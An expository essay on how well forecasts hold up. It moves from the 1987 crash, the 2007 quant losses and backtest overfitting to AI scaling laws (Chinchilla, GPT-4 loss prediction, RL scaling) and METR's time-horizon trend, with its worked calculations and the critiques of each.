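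On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than 20%. Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein later calculated that, under the model's bell curve, the day's fall in stock-index futures had a probability of about 1 in 10^160. Since then, options that pay off in a crash have cost more than the formula implies. For example, an option to sell the index at 10% below its current level might have an implied volatility of 25%, compared with 18% for an option at the current level. Traders call this difference the volatility skew.

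One objection to MacKenzie and Millo is that the formula was correct all along and traders needed a few years to learn it. MacKenzie replies that, if so, the fit would not have worsened after 1987. But traders might have learned from the formula in the 1970s and from the crash in 1987, with prices becoming more accurate both times. MacKenzie thinks the skew is too large for that to be the whole explanation. He attributes it partly to market participants guarding against another crash, since the 1987 crash nearly bankrupted a chain of dealers.

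Older prices complicate his account. Mixon (2009) found that implied volatility far exceeded actual volatility in the nineteenth century and that the gap has since shrunk considerably, which is consistent with the model having affected the level of prices. But he also found a skew in the old prices, long before anyone could have abandoned the formula, so the relative calm of 1976 to 1987 may have been the exception.

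Using a model can also make its assumptions less true. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* reserves the term in its title for such cases. Portfolio insurance is a plausible example from 1987. Pension funds and other investors followed the logic of the option hedge, selling stock-index futures as prices fell to protect themselves. One fund can do this without moving the market much, but on 19 October many sold at once into a market with few buyers, which helped produce the sudden jump that the model excludes. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall these sales caused.

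### August 2007

Twenty years later, a smaller crisis hit funds that traded shares according to statistical patterns much like those McLean and Pontiff studied. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost about 30% of its value in a week in August 2007, and the bank and other investors put $3 billion into it. Goldman's finance chief, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row."

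If daily returns followed a bell curve, a loss of 7 standard deviations would happen about once in 3 billion years, and the chance of a 25-standard-deviation loss on any given day would be about 3 in 10^138. Several such days in one week, as Viniar described, are overwhelming evidence that either the estimated standard deviation or the bell curve was wrong, not that the bank was unlucky.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo examined the episode by simulating a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently done badly and selling short those that had done well. It lost 6.85% between 7 and 9 August, then regained most of that on 10 August. A fund that had borrowed to take positions four times as large would have lost about 27% over the three days. The overall stock market moved much less. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trading records, so they offered their explanation as a hypothesis.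 They suggested that a large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, which caused losses at other funds that had bought the same shares for similar reasons. Those funds would then have reduced their own positions to limit the risk, making the losses worse.

On this account, the risk models had been fitted to years when fewer people used these strategies. The growing number of users changed the risk, but daily returns showed little sign of this until they all tried to exit their positions. A longer price record would not have helped much, because even fewer people used the strategies in the earlier years it would have added.

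### The best of N worthless strategies

Some trading models fail even when other traders don't react to them, because the pattern they relied on was a coincidence. A researcher who tests enough strategies on past data will find one that would have made money, even if all of them are worthless. Choosing a strategy because it fits such coincidences is called backtest overfitting.

Investors often score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. The US stock market's long-run ratio is around 0.4, and a strategy with a ratio of 1 would interest many investors. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of 0, but its measured ratio over y years of data varies by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, or 0.45 for five years.

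If a researcher tries N independent strategies of this kind, the best measured ratio grows roughly in line with

√(2 × ln N) × 1/√y

This approximation is somewhat too high unless N is very large. More exact calculations for five years of data give an expected best ratio of about 0.7 from 10 strategies, 1.1 from 100 and 1.45 from 1,000. David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and two colleagues calculated in 2014 that 45 trials are enough for an expected best ratio of 1. The winning strategy's true ratio is still 0, so an investor should expect a ratio of 0 from it next year.

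The square root and the logarithm make the growth slow, so going from 100 strategies to 10,000 raises the approximate figure by only about 40%. Most of the distortion comes from the first few dozen trials, which a researcher can run in an afternoon and may not think of as trials. Changing the day a strategy trades, or dropping a bad year from the data, counts as a trial.

A reader who sees only the best backtest cannot tell whether a Sharpe ratio of 1 is impressive without knowing how many other backtests the researcher ran. Bailey and López de Prado therefore proposed reporting that number and discounting the result accordingly. Variants of one strategy tend to succeed and fail together, so a hundred of them may amount to only ten or twenty independent trials. Testing on held-out data helps only if the researcher avoids the hydrologists' mistake of returning to the same data after each failure.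 The same caution applies to people who choose among models of AI progress.

### What people can forecast about markets

The size of price movements is much easier to forecast than their direction. Large movements, up or down, tend to follow large movements. Robert Engle published a statistical model of this in 1982, and in the 1990s the bank J. P. Morgan popularised a very simple rule for daily use:

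tomorrow's variance = 0.94 × today's estimate + 0.06 × (today's return)²

The variance is the square of the volatility. Suppose the estimated daily volatility is 1% and the market falls 5%. The new variance is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44, so the estimated volatility for tomorrow rises to about 1.6%.

Traders know about this pattern but have not removed it, because they can't tell whether to buy or sell the share just from knowing that tomorrow will be volatile. They can buy options, which become more valuable when volatility rises, but that mainly raises the price of options, which removes the easy profit without preventing the volatility.

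Banks use such estimates to compute value at risk, the loss they should exceed on only a stated share of days, often 1%. Under rules that the Basel Committee of banking supervisors introduced in 1996, a bank counts how often its losses exceeded this figure in the past 250 trading days. At the 1% level, a perfectly calibrated model would average 2.5 such days. It would have five or more about 11% of the time, and ten or more only about 0.03% of the time. Supervisors examine a model with five or more and can require the bank to hold more capital, and they normally presume that a model with ten or more is faulty. Because this procedure tests the model against actual losses, Saur's view that nobody can do more than face-validate a social model is too strong here.

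These tests treat a loss ten times the stated figure the same as one just above it, and a model that overstates risk in calm years and understates it in a crisis may pass them for a long time. In 2002 Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien compared the models of six large US banks with a simple volatility model fitted to each bank's own profits and losses. The simple model generally did at least as well, and the banks' worst losses tended to come close together. A rule like J. P. Morgan's raises its risk estimate after the first bad day in such a cluster, but it does not predict that day.

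Defenders of financial economics can also point out that Samuelson's theory implies unpredictable returns, so being unable to forecast next month's share prices does not show that the theory failed. The practical advice that follows from the theory, to hold a broad range of shares cheaply and not try to outguess the market, agrees well with Jensen's results. But returns would also look unpredictable if prices moved for no good reason, or if economists had bad models, so their unpredictability is weak evidence that prices are right.

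### Levels of uncertainty

In *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!*, Lo and Mueller (2010) divide uncertainty into five levels and argue that a forecaster has to choose methods to suit the level. They reject the hope that economics will become as predictive as physics. They also reject, as too sweeping, the conclusion some critics drew after the financial crisis that fear and greed drive markets, that nobody can put them into equations, and that investors should rely on experienced judgement. Lo was the chief investment strategist of a firm that used quantitative methods, so he had a stake in the answer.

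At the first level, a known law fixes the outcome, as with a frictionless weight on a spring. The second is like an honest casino that posts its odds, so the gambler knows every probability but not the next result. At the third, the casino is honest but doesn't post its odds. The gambler has to estimate them from experience, and with enough data he can do so as precisely as he likes. At the fourth, the casino may be dishonest and sometimes changes its rules without notice, and more data helps only up to a point. At the fifth, neither data nor reasoning helps. Lo and Mueller place economics and finance mostly at the fourth level.

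This example applies a third-level method to a fourth-level problem. Suppose a market is calm on 95% of days, with a daily volatility of 1%, and in crisis on the other 5%, with a volatility of 4%. A modeller who pools all the days will find a volatility of about 1.3% and, if she assumes a bell curve, expect a one-day loss of more than 5% about once in 50 years. Such losses will actually happen about once in 190 trading days, or more than once a year, and most of them will fall close together.

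Lo and Mueller blame almost every failure of a quantitative model in finance on a mismatch of this kind. This claim is hard to test, because people usually discover the level of a problem only when a model fails. The classification is more useful before a failure, when it can help people ask which parts of a model rest on a stable relation and which rest on a market habit that traders could change. For example, the arithmetic of the option hedge is stable, but the assumption that there will be someone to trade with depends on what traders choose to do.

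They also stress that a problem can change level. Solar eclipses were mysterious omens 3,000 years ago, and astronomers can now predict them with certainty, but those predictions do not affect the eclipses. The modeller in the example could improve her forecast a great deal by fitting separate volatilities for calm and crisis. If the market only ever had those two states, enough data would reduce her problem to the third level. But if traders borrowed more because her model made them feel safer, they might create a new state, and she would have no data to estimate how often it would occur.

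## AI scaling laws: predicting training loss and task performance

How well a language model will predict text is one of the easier things to forecast in AI, because publishing the forecast changes neither the text nor the model. A published forecast of a share price, by contrast, can move the price.

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, often billions of them, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. For each token,

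loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

and the training loss is the average over many tokens. A model that gave the right token a probability of 10% every time would have a loss of 2.30. At 50% the loss would be 0.69.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls regularly as developers increase the model's size, the training data or the compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). They described these trends, which span more than seven orders of magnitude, as power laws. This means that each doubling of an input cuts the loss by the same percentage, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Kepler's rule that a planet's year grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the sun is also a power law. Newton later derived Kepler's exponent from gravity, but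 no settled theory yet gives the exponents for language models, so researchers have to fit them to data.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known fit comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and described their final losses with the formula

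L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on finite data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives

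L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. Doubling the number of parameters would cut the middle term by 21% but lower the total loss by less than 1%.

Hoffmann and colleagues had theoretical reasons for dividing the loss into these three parts. The theory they cited, some of which was developed for much simpler networks, suggested exponents of about 1/2, well above the ones they found.

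### Larger models or more data

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less data. Kaplan's team advised that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

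By then developers had built several very large models in line with Kaplan's advice. Four of the five that Hoffmann and colleagues list, with 175 to 530 billion parameters, were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. The amount of data hardly varied, so comparing these models could not show whether more data would have been better. Lucas's economist similarly could not estimate the effect of expected inflation from data in which it hardly varied.

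DeepMind tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla, with the 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of the example above. It took about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. For Gopher, the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. The test was out of sample, because Chinchilla was more than four times as large as any model in the fit. But it compared only two large models, with none in between, and Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which improves results by itself.

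Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly by using the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length. The schedule sets how quickly the adjustments to the model shrink during training. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's law on two datasets and found three other causes: the omission of the network's last layer from the compute count, the length of the warm-up phase at the start of training, and a failure to retune the optimiser for each model size. Correcting all three brought the results into close agreement with Hoffmann's, and careful decay of the learning rate was not essential to this agreement.

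In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) also attributed the discrepancy between the two laws mainly to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team had excluded embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which is a negligible part of a large model but not of a small one. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial results for models as small as Kaplan's, left out the embeddings, and fitted a new power law. Its coefficient was close to Kaplan's. Kaplan's law therefore described small models fairly well but was a poor guide for developers who applied it to models a hundred times larger.

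Hoffmann's formula had a fault too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit by reading the losses of about 240 models from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The published coefficients did not fit these data. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 accounted for much of the mismatch, and one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values. The paper had also reported the exponent for model size to within 0.001, a precision that would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The refitted formula is

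L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The refit predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, 2% above the original fit's 1.94. Most of that loss is the floor E, which no amount of training can reduce, and the difference is about 15% of the loss above the original floor. The difference grows with extrapolation. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data, the original coefficients predict 1.81, slightly below the refit's floor, while the refit predicts 1.89.

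The refit also changes the practical advice. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows with compute C as

D/N = K × C^((α − β)/(α + β))

where K is a constant. If α and β are equal, the ratio never changes. With the published exponents it rises by about 25% for every tenfold increase in compute, and at Chinchilla's scale the original fit recommends about 70 tokens per parameter. DeepMind had actually used 20, relying on two other methods, and the refit also gives about 20. Developers still quote this as a rule of thumb, but it minimises only the training loss for a given training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, many developers now deliberately train smaller models on far more data, because a small model is cheaper to run.

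### Predicting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more demanding test. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss L from its training compute C with the formula L = aC^b + c, fitted to models trained in the same way with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. OpenAI used no partial results from GPT-4 and measured the loss on its own code that was not in the training data. It described the prediction as highly accurate, and a chart in the report shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve.

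Few forecasters in any field extrapolate by a factor of 10,000 and then check the result. However, OpenAI did not publish a figure for the forecast's error, and it withheld the model's size, compute and training method, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. A company is also more likely to publish a forecast that succeeded than one that failed.

The Chinchilla formula has done less well in independent tests on smaller models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to training runs that used little compute and tested it on runs that used more. The paper concluded that the formula "is not a great predictive model", and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. In a comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the formula explained 99.5% of the variation in the losses used to fit it, but its errors were about three times as large far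 outside the fitted range as inside it. Both papers propose replacement formulas, which gave the researchers a reason to look for weaknesses in the old one. Their results still show that a nearly perfect fit is poor evidence that a formula will predict accurately far outside the fitted range.

### How a smooth fall becomes a jump

Users care less about a language model's loss than about whether it can write a program or solve a problem. On many such tasks, models score close to zero until they reach a certain size, beyond which scores rise steeply. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps result from how the tasks are scored.

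Suppose an arithmetic problem has a ten-token answer, and a model gets credit only if all ten tokens are right. If the model's loss on each token is ℓ, it produces each correct token with probability e^(−ℓ) and the whole answer with probability e^(−10ℓ). The table assumes that each tenfold increase in compute halves ℓ.

| Relative compute | Loss per token | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
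| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would get about two right. A forecaster with only those two scores would have little reason to expect 37 right answers from a model with a hundred times the compute of the second. Yet across these models, the share of correct tokens rises smoothly and the loss falls steadily.

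This mechanism can't explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) replaced the all-or-nothing score on two multiple-choice benchmarks with the probability of the correct answer and with a Brier score. Performance still began to improve only after training loss fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures changing abruptly together, which suggests a real reorganisation inside the network. So a forecaster who sees a flat score at small scale should check a finer measure, though it may be flat too.

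### Why task scores are harder to predict

A forecaster cannot simply predict the loss and convert it into a score, because scoring is not the only problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed why this fails on multiple-choice tests. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely a model's result on each question followed its training compute.

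For about 90% of the questions on ARC Challenge, a science test, compute had a correlation above 0.75 with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct answer among everything it could have written. The usual scoring divides the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result into right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

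Accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and each of three wrong ones 20%, it chooses correctly. If it gives 40% to the correct answer and 60% to a single wrong one, it chooses wrongly, though the loss on the correct answer is the same. Extra compute tends to raise the probability of plausible wrong options along with the right one, by amounts that vary widely between questions. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong options can change the score on one question but not on another. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so using it did not restore the correlation.

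In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at how often a simple curve connects loss to task scores. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, were very noisy or showed no trend.

The trends also depended on choices that seem harmless. To compare models trained on different data, researchers measure their loss on a common set of validation text. On one reading test, changing this text from web pages to computer code reversed which training data seemed better. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks with the same tasks in a second study and found clearly different trends for three of them. CommonsenseQA, for example, scaled cleanly in one study but not in the other, which used a different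 number of answer choices.

The 39% is the share of tasks that a simple curve fits, so it isn't a success rate for forecasts. Some tasks may have looked trendless only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, as Lourie and colleagues found for BoolQ in the second study. Gadre's team had also reported that averaging dozens of benchmarks gives a clearer trend than any one of them. Averaging helps forecast general progress, but not whether the next model will have a particular dangerous skill.

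Some task forecasts have nevertheless been accurate. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, based on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the share of problems solved. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. On a different task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had scored lower than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

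Forecasts made without a scaling law have also been wrong. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, but Chinchilla had passed that score by March 2022.

### Reinforcement learning

The Chinchilla formula describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers now follow this with a great deal of reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for a scaling law for this stage. They predicted the pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed, with an S-shaped curve:

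R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is its ceiling, C is the compute spent, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 6,000 and 56% after 18,000.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, then continued training to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 45,000. In both cases, the later pass rates closely followed the prediction.

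Khatri and colleagues tested these extrapolations by continuing the same run to two or three times the compute, not on held-out larger runs of the kind OpenAI described for GPT-4. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems set aside from the same collection as the training problems. Such a test is easy to pass when the pass rate is near its ceiling. In the illustration above, doubling the compute from 18,000 to 36,000 hours raises the pass rate by only 2 percentage points, so a forecast of no change would be almost right. Developers increase compute in larger steps. According to the paper, OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

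The ceiling also depends on the training method. In one comparison, computing the network's last step at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. In some runs with small batches of problems, the pass rate on the set-aside problems kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving, so a forecaster could have predicted the pass rate correctly and still been wrong about the benchmark scores.

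*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two different formulas to the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model and extrapolated them to step 350. Both fitted the observed scores well, so the fit gave little reason to prefer either. This forecast, too, extended the same training run to less than twice its length.

### Compute at the time of use

A model's score also depends on inference compute, the computation it uses while answering. Developers can let it write out longer reasoning or try a problem several times. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 40% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 100. A correct attempt is useful only if someone can tell which one it is.

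*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted power laws relating pretraining compute to error on school mathematics problems, with a separate fit for each number of attempts per problem. Error was measured as the negative logarithm of the pass rate. The exponent rose from 0.12 to 0.38 as the number of attempts grew, so a tenfold increase in pretraining compute removes about 24% of the reducible error at the lowest exponent and about 58% at the highest. The number of attempts also affects how predictable the results are. The study's forecasts are based on pretraining compute, so they don't test how a finished model's score will grow with more inference compute.

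When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart in which the model's score on a mathematics competition rose steadily with the logarithm of inference compute. The chart shows measurements already made, so to test the trend as a forecast, someone would have to fit it to results at small compute budgets and publish a prediction for a much larger budget before running the model at that budget.

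### A law for one recipe

There is good evidence that scaling laws can predict training loss. The GPT-4 forecast specified a result in advance and extrapolated much further than most engineers would risk. Other researchers also properly settled the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams, by reproducing both results and finding why they differed. I know of no other AI forecasts with as good a record.

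Critics can reply that these successes all kept the type of network, the training data and the training method fixed. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, noted that Hoffmann's results put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters with one dataset and fitting method and at 73 billion with another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) refitted the Chinchilla formula for diffusion models, which generate text differently, and found that they need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data for the same compute. Even with a single training setup, Hoffmann and colleagues found that their trend curved at high compute, so small and large models gave different projections. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

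Aerodynamicists use fitted constants too, but the conservation laws still hold if their turbulence model fails, whereas a developer has no underlying law to rely on if a fitted exponent stops working. She can train a series of small models with the new recipe and fit the curve again, which takes far less compute than the final run. The new fit is usually good enough for deciding how to allocate next month's compute.

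Scaling laws are less useful to a government or an investor who wants to predict AI three years ahead. A scaling law takes the amount of compute and data as given, as a climate projection takes emissions as given, so someone still has to predict how much companies will spend. That spending depends partly on how much the companies believe in scaling laws. Training methods will probably change as well. The Chinchilla formula, published in 2022, has no term for the reinforcement learning that later improved models' reasoning so much. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks ability closely as long as the pretraining data stay the same, but the data will change over three years. Some forecasters therefore ignore loss and extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

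## METR's time horizon: extending a trend in AI task length

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research organisation. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, and calls this the system's 50% time horizon. On a logarithmic chart, the horizons of leading AI models since 2019 lie close to a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit this chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, and presume that it has also encouraged investors.

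### Timing people, then testing AI models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and the longest task takes 30 hours.

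METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of these tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4, the length is 2 hours. Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

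P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the AI model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on an hour-long task and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were usually four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

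A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI model can work unattended for two hours, or that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also depends on which people METR times. When METR tested AI models on problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the problems as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer two hours.

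### Fitting the doubling time

To find a trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date:

log₂(h) = a + (release date)/d

The constant d is the doubling time in days. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. That is 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, or one every 193 days. Kwa and colleagues fitted the line to all the leading models between these dates and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

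They trusted this slope more than any single horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but the trend may still be right. They projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They warned that the trend might change and that the tasks might not represent real work. They said most of their uncertainty came from these two possibilities, which the projected range left out.

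The trend line has no term for computing power, data or training methods. Extending it assumes only that whatever lengthened the horizon in the past will continue to do so at the same pace.

### A forecast for February 2026

AI models released after the fit provide an out-of-sample test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the newer version of METR's task suite. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about 346 days later. With a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for it is

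60 minutes × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes

or 3.2 hours. METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes, nearly four times as long. Even a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of the published interval, would have given only 4.2 hours.

METR had also mentioned faster trends. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days from the 2024 models alone, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that it might have fallen to four months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024.

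| Doubling time | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| 143 days | 5.4 hours |
| 4 months | 7.1 hours |
| 89 days | 15 hours |
| Measured | 12 hours |

The 89-day trend comes closest, but mostly because METR fitted it to data that already contained most of the growth. METR published it about a week before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, using models up to Claude Opus 4.5, so only the last ten weeks or so are out of sample. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the 89-day trend predicts about 9.2 hours and the 207-day trend about 6.7. METR's measurements in this range are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a result of 12 hours is too imprecise to distinguish between the two trends.

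The 207-day trend beat the simplest baseline, a forecast of no change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trend was 1.9 doublings too low, while the baseline would have been 3.6 doublings too low.

The trend had also passed a test in November 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the original suite was 56 minutes, and extending the trend from there gave a prediction of 137 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measured 162 minutes and called the result on-trend. But the interval around that measurement was 75 to 350 minutes, so a doubling time of 143 days would also have passed.

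### The change of task suite

The 207-day forecast and the 12-hour result come from different versions of the suite. In January 2026, METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, the trend line became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though METR used mostly the same AI models for both fits.

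In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) estimated the size of this effect from the seven AI models that METR measured on both versions. On logarithmic scales, the line relating new horizons to old ones has a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite changed every horizon by the same percentage. At 1.206, two models whose old horizons differed by a factor of 2 differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new suite.

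This slope can convert the old forecast to the new scale. Dividing the doubling time of 207 days by 1.206 shortens it to 172 days and gives a forecast of about 4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Using the top of Costa's interval for the slope gives 5 hours. The change of suite therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 3.2 and 12 hours. However, the slope is estimated from only seven models, none with a horizon above about five and a half hours. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models measured on both suites. METR could not easily provide that many, partly because companies had withdrawn some older models.

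### Whether every doubling is the same step

METR's chart shows every tenfold increase in task length as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these steps are equally hard for AI models by estimating the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks and comparing it with the time people needed. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

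They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and scored both on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The curve did better on all 12 scores, mostly because it improved the estimates for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Their analysis also gives each AI model an ability score, which is estimated partly from the human times but is not in minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the horizons from METR's straight-line approach. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its figures in minutes are wrong. The forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 1 to 12 hours, above the flat stretch, so this problem probably has little to do with the forecast's failure.

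### Measuring near the top of the scale

In January 2026, one of the method's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The measurements are particularly weak for the longest tasks, because METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly criticizes the original task suite for having only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours, the range that mattered most in 2025.

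METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fitting program had mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made all the curves too shallow and lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest AI models. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

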